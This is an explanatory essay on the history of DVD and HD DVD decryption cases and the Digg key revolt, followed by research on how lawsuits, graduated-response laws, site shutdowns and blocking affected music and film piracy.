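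That is a good argument for stopping such a program early, but by August 2000 DeCSS had been out for ten months. Corley said that an injunction would be like locking the barn door after the horse had gone. Kaplan admitted that this had troubled him, but replied that if wide distribution were a defense, every defendant would have a reason to get other people to copy the program too. He added that a court can stop a man from burning a pasture even when a wildfire is already heading toward it. The order only had to stop a popular website from distributing DeCSS to people who didn't yet have it, even if the program remained easy to find elsewhere.

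Kaplan also barred Corley from linking to sites that offered DeCSS, mainly because American courts could not easily reach foreign sites. To protect ordinary links, he limited such bans to people who knew the program was on the other site, knew offering it was illegal, and linked to it to spread it. Corley's site replaced its links with a plain-text list of more than 200 addresses that readers could paste into a browser, according to a Salon story excerpted in Linux Today's *A bug in the legal code?*. Judge Jon Newman upheld both bans for the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), comparing DeCSS to a skeleton key. He conceded that the court had to either restrict some communication or tolerate some decryption, and deferred to Congress on which.

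The trial produced little evidence about how many people used DeCSS. The studios agreed that they had no direct evidence of anyone decrypting a film with it and sending the film over the internet. Copying a film this way was slow in 2000. The studios' expert decrypted *Sleepless in Seattle* in 20 to 45 minutes, then spent 10 to 20 hours matching the sound to the compressed picture. Swapping the result for a copy of *The Matrix* with someone he met in a chat room took about six more hours. Kaplan nevertheless thought it significant that advertisements for pirated films had multiplied after DeCSS appeared.

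DVD CCA's lawsuit in California was based on trade secret law, which protects information only while it stays secret. One of the defendants, Andrew Bunner, had posted DeCSS because he thought it would help other Linux users. In January 2000 the trial judge ordered him to take it down, saying that a ruling the other way would encourage people who took secrets to post them "as quickly as possible and as widely as possible". Bunner complied, according to a filing by his lawyers published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2001).

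An appeals court threw out the order as a prior restraint on speech. In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the Supreme Court of California disagreed, holding that the order was constitutional if trade secret law justified it, and sent the case back to decide that question. In February 2004 the California Court of Appeal ruled that trade secret law did not justify the order. DVD CCA had offered no evidence that CSS was still secret when Bunner posted the program, and by the time it sued, DeCSS had spread so far that the technology "may have lost its trade secret status". The judges stressed that the record was limited and that only a trial could settle the question. DVD CCA had already moved to drop the case.

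Corley lost and Bunner won over the same program, DeCSS, and neither result made much difference to people looking for it. The results differed because wide distribution can end a trade secret but is no defense under the DMCA. People who copy a secret fast enough can therefore win under trade secret law, as the trial judge had feared.

Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen with breaking into data that he had no right to see. An Oslo court acquitted him in January 2003, reasoning that he had bought his discs and was entitled to watch them. A higher court acquitted him again that December.

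### Haiku, shirts and a prime number

David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, collected versions of the DVD code in an online gallery. He wanted to show that nobody could draw a line between programs and other speech. His exhibits included a description in plain English, a T-shirt and a recording of someone singing the code with a guitar, as Gallagher (2001) reported in *Movie Industry Frowns on Professor's Software Gallery*. Seth Schoen, a programmer, argued for DeCSS in a poem of 465 haiku. Others competed to write the shortest program that could unscramble a DVD and got it down to 434 bytes, which fits on a business card.

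Phil Carmody turned DeCSS into a prime number. Any file is a string of bytes and can be read as one very large number. Carmody compressed the source code and called the resulting number *k*. Decompression software ignores whatever comes after the end of a compressed file, so he could add bytes there without damaging the program. Multiplying *k* by 256² adds two empty bytes, and he found that filling them with 2,083 made the whole number prime, as PrimePages' *illegal prime* explains:

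*k* × 256² + 2083.

Anyone who saves this number as a file and decompresses it gets the source code back, so a list of interesting primes could contain an illegal program.

Mark Litvack, an anti-piracy lawyer for the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), told Gallagher that the shirt and the song would not necessarily worry the association, since a shirt can't decrypt a film. But PrimePages notes that the industry had sued makers of DeCSS shirts. A USENIX conference slide, *OTHER DeCSS ISSUES*, concluded that the gallery, the haiku and the shirts would all be illegal under the reasoning in Corley's case.

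Litvack had a point about the protest copies. They made DeCSS famous, but using the code in the gallery to watch or copy a film took a fair amount of technical knowledge. Touretzky had heard of new software that let anyone turn a DVD into a file with little effort. He said he would probably not post it. He cared more about speech than about copying films, and he was "really interested in not getting sued".

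### Copying software in the shops

321 Studios, a company in Missouri, sold DVD X Copy, a boxed program for people who wanted to copy a DVD without learning how the encryption worked. It advertised the program as a way to back up discs its customers owned, and asked a federal court in San Francisco to declare it lawful. In February 2004 Judge Susan Illston ruled that the program violated the DMCA, whatever customers did with their copies, and ordered the company to stop selling it. 321 Studios then released a version without the decryption code. Customers could still copy protected films by adding a free program from the internet, but the company went out of business that August.

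RealNetworks, a Seattle software company, was more careful. It had a CSS license, and its program RealDVD kept the film encrypted when saving a disc to a hard drive and added a second lock that tied the copy to the customer's own computers. A court halted sales within days of the launch in autumn 2008. In August 2009 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel wrote that copying one's own disc for personal use might well be legal, but that selling a tool to do it was not. RealNetworks settled in March 2010, gave up the product and paid the other side $4.5 million in legal costs.

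Free tools stayed easy to find throughout this period. DVD Decrypter and DVD Shrink copied discs on Windows. Volunteers at VideoLAN, the project behind the VLC media player, wrote libdvdcss, a small software library that decrypts CSS discs using the player keys that Stevenson's work exposed. They released a new version in July 2026, more than 26 years after Kaplan's first order.

Music CDs give a rough idea of what would have happened without the ban. They had no encryption, so the DMCA did not forbid tools for copying them. From 2001 Apple gave away iTunes, which could copy a CD to a computer in minutes, and Microsoft put the same feature into Windows. Neither company offered a similar feature for film DVDs. File size explains some of this, since a decrypted film of 4.3 gigabytes or more filled a good part of a hard drive in 2000. People also replay songs more often than films. But by 2008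 ordinary computers had plenty of room, and RealNetworks evidently expected people to pay for a DVD copying feature, so the law is the most likely reason that Apple and Microsoft never added one.

No one knows how many more people would have copied their discs with it. The rulings did much less to reduce piracy, because one person with a free tool can decrypt a film and supply it to everyone else.

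### The HD DVD key

HD DVD and Blu-ray, two rival high-definition formats, used a new encryption system called the Advanced Access Content System (AACS). Its 128-bit keys were too long to find by trying every possibility. Each player had its own device keys, which it combined with a block of data on the disc to get a "processing key". It then used the processing key and the volume ID, a number identifying the disc, to get the keys for the film. The licensing body, AACS LA, could change the block of data on new discs so that a player whose device keys had leaked could not decrypt them. But one processing key worked for most of the discs then on sale, and anyone who had it could skip the device keys.

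On December 26, 2006, someone calling himself muslix64 posted a decryption program on Doom9, a forum about copying video. It came without keys, so users had to find one for each film. On February 11, 2007, another forum member, arnezami, found the processing key by watching his computer's memory while it played a disc. According to Ethan Zuckerman, who wrote about online activism, a Wired blog printed the key two days later, along with links to software that let non-experts decrypt discs. For the next two months, few people outside the DVD hacking scene came across the key.

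AACS LA sent its first legal letters on April 17, and in one of them it asked Google to stop listing pages that contained the key. As the EFF explained at the time, AACS LA argued that the key was part of a tool for getting around copy protection and did not claim copyright in the number itself. The DMCA normally protects a host from copyright infringement claims if it removes the infringing material on request, but offering a circumvention tool may be a separate offense that this protection doesn't cover. A host might therefore owe $200 to $2,500 for each offer even if it took the key down promptly.

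On April 30 a blogger called Rudd-O published the key and asked his readers to spread it. An article about it reached the front page of Digg, a site where users ranked news stories by voting, with some 15,000 votes. Digg then received a letter of its own and, on May 1, began removing stories and closing accounts. At 1 p.m. Pacific time its chief executive, Jay Adelson, asked users to help protect the site from lawsuits that could quickly shut it down. They submitted the key faster than the staff could delete it, and for a while every story on the front page linked to it, according to Princeton CITP's *Digg Users Revolt Over AACS Key*. The site repeatedly went down. The Register's *Digg buried by users in piracy face-down* reported that the moderators gave up about eight hours after Adelson's appeal. Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, promised to stop deleting stories and put the key in the title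 of his own post.

The next day Zuckerman found 320,000 pages with the key on Google. The BBC reported almost 700,000 on May 4, and by the summer EDUCAUSE Review reported well over 1.5 million. These numbers are rough because Google estimates its totals, and the last count was for "09 F9", the first two bytes of the key, which could also appear on unrelated pages. Some sellers had also started adding the key to unrelated eBay auctions to attract searches, according to a commenter on Princeton's blog.

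Even so, this is about as clear a backfire as Streisand's photograph, because the key had attracted little attention in its first eleven weeks online. The letters alone may not have caused the surge in posts, since they had been going out for two weeks before it began. Digg seems to have triggered it by deleting its users' posts.

Other sites had less trouble. Slashdot left the key up, and only a small set of its articles were tagged with it. According to an editor Zuckerman quoted, about a dozen Wikipedia administrators got the situation under control in about an hour by deleting articles and blocking users. They had years of practice fighting vandals and tools built for it, but the key was still on a discussion page when Zuckerman looked.

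He also thought the number was unusually easy to spread. It was short enough to hide in a photograph or print on a shirt, and the people posting it expected nothing worse than a letter. Nobody faced criminal charges for finding or publishing it.

### How many people could use the key

Probably only a small fraction of the people who posted the key could have decrypted a disc with it, though nobody counted. They would have needed a high-definition disc, a drive that could read it, the right software and the volume ID, though the ID was sometimes just the film's title and a date. HD DVD had been on sale for only about a year, and few people had a drive for it in their computers. Most of the people voting on Digg were probably angry about the deletions and had never wanted to copy an HD DVD.

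Steve Worona opened his EDUCAUSE Review article with what appeared to be the key, but admitted in the last lines that he had rearranged its 16 bytes. His joke worked just as well with a number that could not decrypt anything. In 2007, a programmer added the key to Linux as a marker for detecting memory errors, and it stayed there for 17 years until someone removed it in a routine cleanup.

The computer scientist Edward Felten, who had testified in the DeCSS trial, saw no sense in AACS LA's strategy. The goal was to stop people from sharing films, he wrote in Princeton CITP's *AACS Plays Whack-a-Mole with Extracted Key*, and if the industry couldn't stop them from sharing film files of more than a gigabyte, it had no hope of stopping them from sharing a 16-byte key. Skilled copiers had been able to get the key from Doom9 since February, and one of them was enough to put a film on the internet,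 even if, as the industry's lawyers might have argued, every extra person with a working key was another possible source of films.

### Revoking the key

AACS LA had already started to replace the key before Digg's users revolted. On April 16 it announced that it had revoked the keys of certain software players, which would need an update to play discs made after April 23. The new discs would also use a different processing key, so the number people were putting on shirts in May would work only on older discs.

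Unlike a legal ban, revocation works on every copy of a leaked key at once, including copies in countries where no court order applies. Nobody has to find the copies or persuade a host to remove them. But revocation can't protect discs that people already own, and it forces honest customers to update their players or go without new films.

Replacing keys also works only if attackers take longer to find each new key than the industry takes to replace it. A software player has to keep its keys in memory while it plays a film, on a computer owned by the person the keys are supposed to stop. On May 17, a week before the new discs were due in shops, someone claimed to have extracted the new keys from an advance copy of *The Matrix Trilogy*. An anonymous commenter posted the replacement processing key on Felten's blog on May 23, and arnezami confirmed about a week later that it was genuine. The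 second key worked on the newer discs just as the first had on the older ones, but it never became nearly as famous.

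## Lawsuits and warnings against file sharers, 1999–2013

Music CDs had no encryption, so by the late 1990s anyone with a home computer could turn a track into an MP3, a compressed file small enough to send over a slow connection. Napster, launched in June 1999, gave people an easy way to find each other's MP3s. Sharing copyrighted songs with strangers was already illegal, so the record industry needed only a way to enforce the existing ban. It went after Napster first, and then the people sharing files.

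### From Napster to BitTorrent

When people logged on to Napster, the program sent a list of the songs on their computers to a central index on the company's servers. Anyone who wanted a song searched the index for the address of a computer that had it, then downloaded the file directly from that computer. Napster never stored the music itself, but every search went through its servers, so it could stop all of them. After the record companies sued, a federal court ordered Napster to keep their songs out of the index. Napster couldn't do this reliably, and it shut the service down in July 2001.

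Napster's successors got rid of the central index. On Gnutella, released in 2000, each computer passed a search on to its neighbors, which passed it on to theirs, until it reached one that had the song. No company had to run the network, but searches clogged it as it grew. Kazaa, which followed in 2001, made searching quick again by having users' faster computers keep small indexes for the machines around them. However, a company still distributed the program and could be taken to court.

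BitTorrent, also released in 2001, only transferred files and left searching to websites. It cuts a file into pieces, which downloaders share with each other while still collecting the rest. On earlier networks people had to queue for popular files, but with BitTorrent a file downloads faster the more people want it, as Adermon and Liang explained in *Piracy, Music and Movies* (2010). Sites such as The Pirate Bay listed small "torrent" files, which a program used to identify the pieces and find people who had them. A court could close one of these sites, but anyone could copy its torrents to another.

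The Pew Internet & American Life Project, a research group, surveyed American adults about downloading music before and after Napster closed. *The state of music downloading and file-sharing online* (Rainie, Madden and colleagues, 2004) gives most of the figures below, as percentages of internet users. The last figure comes from *P2P Use Losing Popularity?* in Internet News.

| Survey | Download music | Did so the day before |
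|---|---|---|
| February 2001 | 29% | 6% |
| September 2001 (Napster closed in July) | 26% | 3% |
| October 2002 | 32% | 5% |
| March–May 2003 | 29% | 4% |
| November–December 2003 (lawsuits began in September) | 14% | 1% |
| February 2004 | 18% | 1% |
| January 2005 | 22% | – |

Daily downloading halved around the time Napster closed, but fifteen months later it had nearly recovered, and a larger share of internet users were downloading music than before. Pew's question also covered legal downloads, but there were few of those in 2002. Home connections were getting faster, so downloading might have grown even more if Napster had stayed open. Still, closing it seems to have set downloading back by a year or so at most.

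They may have gained more in October 2010, when a court order closed LimeWire, a popular program for the Gnutella network. The market research firm NPD found that the share of American internet users getting music from peer-to-peer networks, where users download from each other's computers, fell from 16% in late 2007 to 9% in late 2010, according to Digital Trends' *NPD*. NPD linked the decline to the closure, but the order came near the end of those three years, so it can't have caused the whole decline.

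### Suing the users

Kazaa had no central index to close, but anyone on the network could see which songs a computer was offering and find its internet address. In June 2003 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) announced that it would sue individual file sharers, and on September 8 it sued 261 people who were offering 1,000 songs or more. They faced damages of up to $150,000 per violation, and some quickly settled for a reported $2,500 to $10,000 (Rainie, Madden and colleagues, 2004, *The impact of recording industry suits against music file swappers*). By the end of the year the RIAA had sued 382 people, about one for every 90,000 who had been downloading music that spring. Over five years it sued, settled with or threatened at least 30,000 people, according to EFF's *RIAA v. The People*.

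The number of internet users who told Pew they downloaded music fell by about half, from about 35 million to 18 million. Some people had probably just stopped admitting it. But companies that monitored computers directly also found a drop. Nielsen//NetRatings recorded a 41% fall in Kazaa's traffic between late June and late September. Apple's iTunes store, which sold songs legally, did not open to Windows users until mid-October, so it can't have started the decline.

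Sudip Bhattacharjee and three colleagues used software to record how many files more than 2,000 Kazaa users were sharing from March 2003 to March 2004. Most of the heavy sharers cut the number of files they shared by more than 90%, and most of the lighter sharers cut theirs by about two-thirds. After an appeals court made it harder in December 2003 for the RIAA to get names from internet providers, the people still on Kazaa became more active again. Freezenet's *What Filesharing Studies Really Say* (2012) quotes the study at length.

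This is good evidence that people responded to the threat, but it doesn't show that they stopped downloading music. The RIAA was suing people who offered songs, so a nervous user could empty their shared folder and keep downloading. Much music also stayed available on the network. Since every Kazaa user faced the same threat, the researchers had no comparison group and couldn't rule out that people had moved elsewhere.

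Some file sharers had certainly left the most closely watched networks for other sources, as Mary Madden of Pew said in Comscore's *One in Seven Internet Users Say They No Longer Download Music Files* (2004). In February 2004, 24% of music downloaders were getting files by email or instant message, compared with 31% who used peer-to-peer networks. BitTorrent, eMule and iMesh were growing, but each had fewer than 2 million American users. Kazaa lost more than 5 million between November and February, so most of those users can't have gone to those three.

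By January 2005, sixteen months after the first lawsuits, Pew's figure had recovered about half of the lost ground. Part of that recovery was legal, since 17% of downloaders were already using paid services in early 2004. *Lesson Spurned?* (Bachmann, 2007) also concluded that the effect was wearing off, and that the lawsuits had hardly changed how many people used file-sharing networks for films and software. In 2009, 15% of online adults admitted to using peer-to-peer networks or BitTorrent (CircleID, *Pew Reports on the State of P2P, Music Online*). In early 2004, only about 6% had said they used such networks for music. The two questions differ, but the increase suggests that the lawsuits did not put people off for good.

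### Sweden's six months

On April 1, 2009, Sweden put the European directive IPRED into effect. Copyright holders could now ask a court to make an internet provider name the customer behind an internet address. Swedish internet traffic fell 40% overnight.

Adermon and Liang (2014), in *Piracy and music sales*, compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, which had no such reform that year. They estimated that the law cut internet traffic by 16% and raised music sales by 36% over its first six months. They attributed the whole fall in traffic to file sharing because the law did not affect other uses of the internet. If file sharing made up about half of all traffic, as they had assumed in their 2010 working paper, then file sharing fell by about a third.

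The working paper, whose estimates differ slightly, gives the effect by quarter. Traffic was 22.5% lower in the first three months, 14.3% lower in the next three, and only 1.5% lower at the end of the year, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gain in sales of CDs and other physical music also shrank, from 31% to 23% to 9%. Adermon and Liang found no significant effect on sales of cinema tickets or DVDs over the first six months.

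File sharers had probably noticed that nothing was happening to them. By October 2010 copyright holders had filed only a few requests under the law and had obtained no names, because every case was under appeal. Several providers had started deleting the records that would have identified their customers. The trial of The Pirate Bay's operators, which ended in convictions in April 2009, may also explain some of the initial scare, since it got heavy coverage in Sweden.

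Only the rise in digital sales lasted, according to TorrentFreak's (2014) report on the published study. Adermon and Liang suggest that people who stopped file sharing for fear of the law tried streaming services such as Spotify and got used to them. Spotify was also available in Norway and Finland, so its arrival alone doesn't explain why digital sales grew more in Sweden.

### Three strikes in France

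The French law, known as HADOPI after the agency that enforced it, gave file sharers two warnings. If the agency detected them a third time within a year, it could refer them to a court, which could suspend their internet accounts for up to a month. Parliament passed the law in May 2009, the Constitutional Council rejected its main part in June, and an amended version took effect in October. The first warnings went out in September 2010. By the end of 2013 the agency had sent about 2.4 million first warnings and 250,000 second ones, but only 54 cases had led to legal action.

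*The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) compared weekly iTunes sales in France with those in Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium, using data from the four largest record companies from July 2008 to May 2011. French sales followed the other countries' until March 2009, when the bill reached the National Assembly and Google searches for "HADOPI" jumped. From then on, French song sales were on average 22.5% higher than the comparison predicted, and album sales 25% higher. The rise was about 30% for rap and hip hop, which people pirated most, 17% for rock and pop, and 7% for classical, folk, Christian music and jazz. The larger rise in the more pirated genres would fit with pirates having started to buy music, although the differences between genres were not statistically significant.

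The gain lasted at least the two years that the data cover. It may have been shrinking toward the end, but the figures are too noisy to tell. Danaher and colleagues put the gain at €13.8 million a year if independent labels gained as much as the big four, while the agency cost about €12 million a year to run. Their figures leave out films and every music seller except iTunes, and about 80% of French music sales were still physical. The record companies supplied the data, and their international trade body, the IFPI, paid Danaher to present the results and write a non-technical version. TorrentFreak (2019) reported that a later study by Ruben Savelkoul, an economist at KU Leuven, also found that the law affected French music sales, and that people consumed a narrower range of music.

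The main evidence against deterrence is a May 2012 survey of 2,000 French internet users, partly funded by the regional council of Brittany. *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* (Arnold, Darmon and colleagues, 2014) reports that 22% used peer-to-peer networks illegally and 30% used download sites or newsgroups, which HADOPI did not monitor. On average, respondents put the chance of getting caught at 36%.

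People who thought the risk of detection was high used peer-to-peer networks less, but this might not be deterrence, because someone who pirates for years without a warning learns that the risk is low. To address this problem, Arnold and colleagues used the fact that about 12% of respondents wrongly believed HADOPI monitored people swapping files offline, for instance on USB drives. These people also thought detection was more likely, and their mistake presumably did not otherwise affect whether they used peer-to-peer networks. When the researchers looked only at differences in perceived risk that came from this mistake, they found no statistically significant effect on piracy.

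They concluded that the law had no substantial deterrent effect, but their data are too weak to support that. In the simple comparison, people who put the risk 10 points higher were about 1 point less likely to use peer-to-peer networks. The corrected estimate was larger, at about 5 points, but so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. A statistical test also gave no sign that the correction was needed. The survey is therefore weak evidence of a modest deterrent effect. Only 3.6% of the respondents had received a warning, so the survey couldn't show what the warnings themselves did.

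Arnold and colleagues also checked whether people were replacing peer-to-peer networks with unmonitored sources, and found no sign of this in the sample as a whole. But among people with many pirates in their social circle, those who used unmonitored sources were less likely to use peer-to-peer networks. Better-informed users apparently avoided the law by switching.

The two French results can both be right. Danaher and colleagues measured purchases by all iTunes users, while Arnold and colleagues measured whether individual internet users pirated at all, and people can buy more music without giving up piracy. The studies also made different comparisons. If the publicity in 2009 made the whole country a little more cautious, French sales would rise relative to those in neighboring countries, but a survey comparing French people with each other three years later would not detect it. The change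 was also small. French iTunes sales rose by about 90,000 songs a week, which could be one extra song each from 90,000 people. A sample of 2,000 from France's roughly 40 million internet users would include four or five of those buyers.

The researchers disagree about why sales rose. Arnold and colleagues credit public education about piracy and legal services. But sales started to rise in March 2009, and the agency didn't begin its campaigns or warnings until 2010, so neither can have started the rise. The remaining explanation is the news coverage, through which people heard both that they might get caught and that they could buy music online. The sales data can't separate the effects of these two messages.

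### Did cheap legal music do more?

In *The Decline of Online Piracy* (2019), Quintais and Poort argue that affordable legal services reduced piracy and that enforcement mostly didn't. They surveyed 34,673 people in thirteen countries in 2017 about music, films, series, books and games, and had comparable figures from 2014 for six European countries. The share of internet users who had pirated anything in the past year fell from 69% to 52% in Poland, from 47% to 38% in Sweden and from 45% to 40% in France. It also fell in Spain and Britain but rose by one point in Germany. Google, which receives large numbers of demands to remove links to pirated material, paid for the research.

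Their main evidence for the role of price is that richer countries had fewer pirates for each person who used legal sources. Spain had more pirates than its income would predict, despite extensive and growing enforcement measures. At least 95% of pirates also used legal sources, and they typically consumed twice as much legally as people who never pirated. This suggests that most pirates will pay for things that are convenient and affordable.

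Quintais and Poort also cite two cases in which the legal supply changed. Music piracy in the Netherlands fell between 2008 and 2012, as Spotify and similar services spread. Over the same period, piracy of films and television, which did not yet have an equally good legal service, almost doubled. When the broadcaster NBC took its shows off iTunes in December 2007, piracy of those shows rose by 11.4%. Piracy did not fall significantly when the shows returned the next year, so it may be easier to lose customers to piracy than to win them back.

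These cases are better evidence than the comparison between countries, because rich countries differ from poor ones in much more than what people can afford. Quintais and Poort did not measure how strictly each country enforced its laws, so we can't conclude from their survey that enforcement failed. They also found that although the number of pirates fell, the volume of piracy per person rose for most types of content in most of the European countries, because the remaining pirates consumed more.

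By contrast, Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), who find that enforcement has effects, write in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* that studies fairly uniformly show that measures against users can raise legal sales. They cite the same American, Swedish and French work. This overstates the American evidence, because Bhattacharjee's team measured sharing, not sales. In Sweden, most of the gain was gone after six months. Danaher and colleagues agree that suing or punishing users is expensive and unpopular, which is why the industry turned to targeting websites instead.

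The effects of legal services and enforcement are hard to separate because the two often worked together, much as slowing Google in China had more effect because Baidu could replace it. In a 2010 survey in Sweden, 52% of respondents said they used file-sharing sites less for music than they had a year earlier. Of these, 56% named Spotify as a reason, 34% named the new law and 25% named better legal services, with some giving more than one reason. The law frightened people for about six months, and those who found a good legal service in that time had little reason to return to file sharing.

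## Shutting down and blocking pirate sites, 2011–2026

The record industry could sue people on Kazaa because anyone on the network could see their internet addresses. Someone who streams a film from a website doesn't share it with other users, so copyright holders can't easily find them. Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018), in *Catch Me if You Can*, cite a 2011 survey in which 80% of Germans who watched films and series from unlicensed sources mainly used streaming sites and file hosts, while 2% mainly used BitTorrent. Copyright holders, with help from police and courts, went after the sites rather than their users.

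File hosts, also called cyberlockers, stored the films that people uploaded. Link sites stored no films but kept searchable lists of links to the file hosts. Police could shut down either kind of site by seizing its servers, or a court could order internet providers to block it.

### The shutdown of kino.to

The German link site kino.to listed about 1.3 million links to some 21,000 films and 106,000 television episodes. Over 99% of the links led to file hosts that the site's owners did not control. On June 8, 2011, police seized the site and arrested 13 people. Visitors then saw a police notice warning that anyone who had made or distributed illegal copies might face prosecution. Courts later sentenced six of the site's managers to prison terms of up to four and a half years.

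Aguiar and his co-authors had records of every web page that 20,000 people visited during 2011, 5,000 each in Germany, France, Italy and Britain. Hardly anyone outside Germany used kino.to, so the researchers used the other three countries to estimate how German visits to pirate sites would have changed without the raid. Compared with those countries, German visits to pirate sites fell by 4.5%. Among the 17% of Germans in the sample who had used kino.to, visits fell by about 27%. If none of them had switched to another site, the fall would have been closer to 79%, kino.to's share of the market.

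Most of the drop came in the first five weeks. By the end of the year, total visits were almost back to their old level. In an earlier version of the study, *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure*, Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2015) called the decline "significant but short-lived".

The market share of kino.to's nearest rival, movie2k.to, rose from about 10% before the raid to about 55% four weeks after it. Then a new site, kinoX.to, opened and immediately took 20%. Within eight weeks of the raid, movie2k.to and kinoX.to each had about a third of the market, and 17 smaller sites shared the rest. Visits to movie2k.to did not fall when kinoX.to arrived, so the new site made the market bigger. Police would then have had to raid several sites to affect as many viewers again.

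A link site is easy to replace because the films are still on the file hosts, usually in many copies. On a site much like kino.to, half the titles had at least 48 alternative links.

The raid also got a lot of press. A hundred people in the German sample had never visited kino.to but clicked on news about its closure, and their visits to pirate sites rose by about 35%. Among non-users who read no such news, visits hardly changed. The researchers sorted the articles by content, with some articles counting in more than one group:

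| What the article covered | Share of articles | Visits to pirate sites by readers who had never used kino.to |
|---|---|---|
| Other pirate sites | 46% | Rose |
| Background on the raid | 44% | No clear change |
| Warnings that viewers could face prosecution | 11% | Fell, but not statistically significant |
| Claims that viewers had nothing to fear | 7% | Rose most |

Some articles quoted lawyers who thought streaming might not count as copying under German law. Others mentioned alternative sites. For example, the technology site Gulli reported that a successor to kino.to was already online, and named it.

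This example of a ban publicizing its target is fragile because it rests on 100 people who rarely visited pirate sites beforehand. The 35% rise is in weekly clicks plus one, so for someone who had never visited a pirate site, it means roughly one extra click every three weeks. People also choose what news they read, and someone looking for a film to watch that week would be more likely to click on a story about a film site. The same readers visited more cinema websites afterwards, which suggests that some of them were simply getting more interested in films.

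The study detected almost no gain for the film industry. Germans did not visit legal video services or Amazon's DVD pages more often than before. But they had few good legal services to switch to in 2011. Discs made up more than 96% of the German home video market, and Netflix did not arrive until 2014.

### Megaupload and the removal of files

Megaupload, unlike kino.to, stored the films itself. At its peak it accounted for 4% of the world's internet traffic. On January 19, 2012, the US Department of Justice shut it down and seized its servers, which held 25 petabytes (25 million gigabytes) of uploads. Police arrested its founder, Kim Dotcom, at his home in New Zealand.

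*Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) studied the shutdown of Megaupload using three American studios' weekly figures for digital film sales and rentals in 12 countries. Megaupload closed everywhere at once, so the study compared countries by how popular the site had been. Nearly 17% of Spanish internet users had visited it in the month before the shutdown, compared with under 2% of American users. Digital sales and rentals rose more in countries where Megaupload had been more popular. Danaher and Smith estimated that the shutdown raised the studios' digital revenue by 6.5–8.5% over the next 18 weeks.

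The estimate is based on only twelve countries. The gain was small in money terms because digital sales, rentals and subscriptions together made up only about 7% of consumer spending on films in 2012.

*Piracy and Box Office Movie Revenues* (Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer, 2017) found a different result for cinemas. It compared weekly takings in 14 countries for films that had been on Megaupload and films that had not. After the shutdown, the films that had been on Megaupload earned less on average than the comparison predicted. Only films showing in many cinemas gained. The researchers propose that people who pirate a film tell their friends about it, which matters most for films without a big advertising budget. Their evidence for this is only suggestive, but it would mean that a shutdown can help the largest studios and hurt smaller ones.

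The arrests also frightened Megaupload's competitors. Fileserve and Filesonic, two other popular file hosts, stopped letting people download files they hadn't uploaded themselves, which made both sites useless for piracy. The sales figures therefore reflect the loss of several large file hosts and any fear the news caused among viewers.

Publishers have also tried to remove pirated books one at a time. In *Can Private Copyright Protection Be Effective?*, Imke Reimers (2016) studied a company that searched for pirated e-books, demanded that websites take them down and had search engines delist them. Sales of the protected titles rose by 15%, according to a 2020 study of British site blocking by Danaher and colleagues. Pirates could have uploaded the books again, but the company could keep sending notices, and readers who found nothing on the first page of search results might well have given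 up.

### Blocking one site or many

The Pirate Bay, the best-known index of torrents, was outside the jurisdiction of most courts that wanted it closed, so they ordered internet providers to block it. A Dutch study of one such order, *Baywatch* (2014) by Joost Poort and three colleagues, found no lasting fall in piracy. The share of Dutch people who got files through The Pirate Bay did not change either, according to a later summary co-written by one of the researchers.

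British courts ordered internet providers to block piracy sites in three waves. The first, in 2012, covered only The Pirate Bay, which reportedly had 3.7 million users in the country. The second, in November 2013, covered 19 video piracy sites, and the third, a year later, covered 53 more. The six providers involved had about 98% of the market.

Everyone in Britain lost access to the sites at once, so Danaher and colleagues compared people who had used them heavily with people who had used them little or not at all. For 2014 they had individual records for 24,620 people. For the first two waves, the data supplier would release only averages for ten groups of users, which makes those results less certain.

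The 2012 block cut visits to The Pirate Bay by 80–95%. The site's heavier users then visited other torrent sites more often, along with VPN services that let them get around the block, but they did not lastingly increase their use of legal services. But after the 2013 wave of blocks, people who had used the blocked sites made about 8% more visits to paid streaming sites than they otherwise would have. After the 2014 wave, the increase was 7–12%, and visits to pirate sites that were still open also fell.

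The average person affected in 2014 made one extra visit to a paid site every four to six months. People who had not been using a paid site were 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points more likely to start. The researchers make no claim about how much total piracy fell, because heavy users' visits to the unblocked sites were already declining before November.

Some of the increase in legal use might also have happened without the block. People who happened to watch a lot of pirated films one autumn would probably have watched fewer that winter anyway, and some might have gone back to Netflix. But this probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because the same shift should have appeared after the Pirate Bay block, and the same method found no lasting rise in legal use then.

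### Did blocking make piracy too much trouble?

Danaher and colleagues think the later waves worked because they made pirated films harder to find. Someone who loses one site can go to another they already know, but someone who loses nineteen may have to try unfamiliar sites, some full of malware, and a Netflix subscription starts to look easier. Roberts described the same friction in China. It would also explain the earlier results. Closing Megaupload broke links all over the internet, while closing kino.to or blocking The Pirate Bay removed one index and left the files where they were.

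The German data give this idea some support. Of the people who had used kino.to, 57% had used no other pirate site. This group switched to alternatives less than those who already knew some, and made 2.6% more visits to cinema websites.

Danaher and colleagues also considered whether fear of the law had driven people away. Such fear should have reduced visits to torrent sites as well as file hosts. In 2013 visits to unblocked file hosts fell but visits to unblocked torrent sites didn't, which fits with people having lost the link sites that led them to the file hosts. This reasoning is plausible but not conclusive, because heavy users of the blocked sites had been moving toward other torrent sites before the block, and that trend could have hidden some effect of fear.

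The shutdown of MegafilmesHD in Brazil fits the theory less well. Police closed the Portuguese-language link site, which had about 60 million visits a month, in November 2015. It stored no films, so by the reasoning above its users should have gone to other link sites without paying for anything. *From Bootleg to Binge* (Danaher, Hersh and Smith, 2025) followed 2,557 Brazilians. It estimated that former users made 20% more visits to other link sites and spent 61% more time there, but also made 6% more visits to Netflix and spent 11% more time on it.

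Across the whole sample, time spent on link sites, including MegafilmesHD, fell by about 40% between the three months before the raid and the three months after. This drop was measured without a comparison group, but it suggests that former users did not fully replace MegafilmesHD with other link sites.

The researchers point out that 40% of their Brazilian sample had used MegafilmesHD, while only 17% of the German sample had used kino.to. That may be part of the answer. But kino.to dominated its market more than MegafilmesHD did, so its users should have had at least as much trouble finding a substitute.

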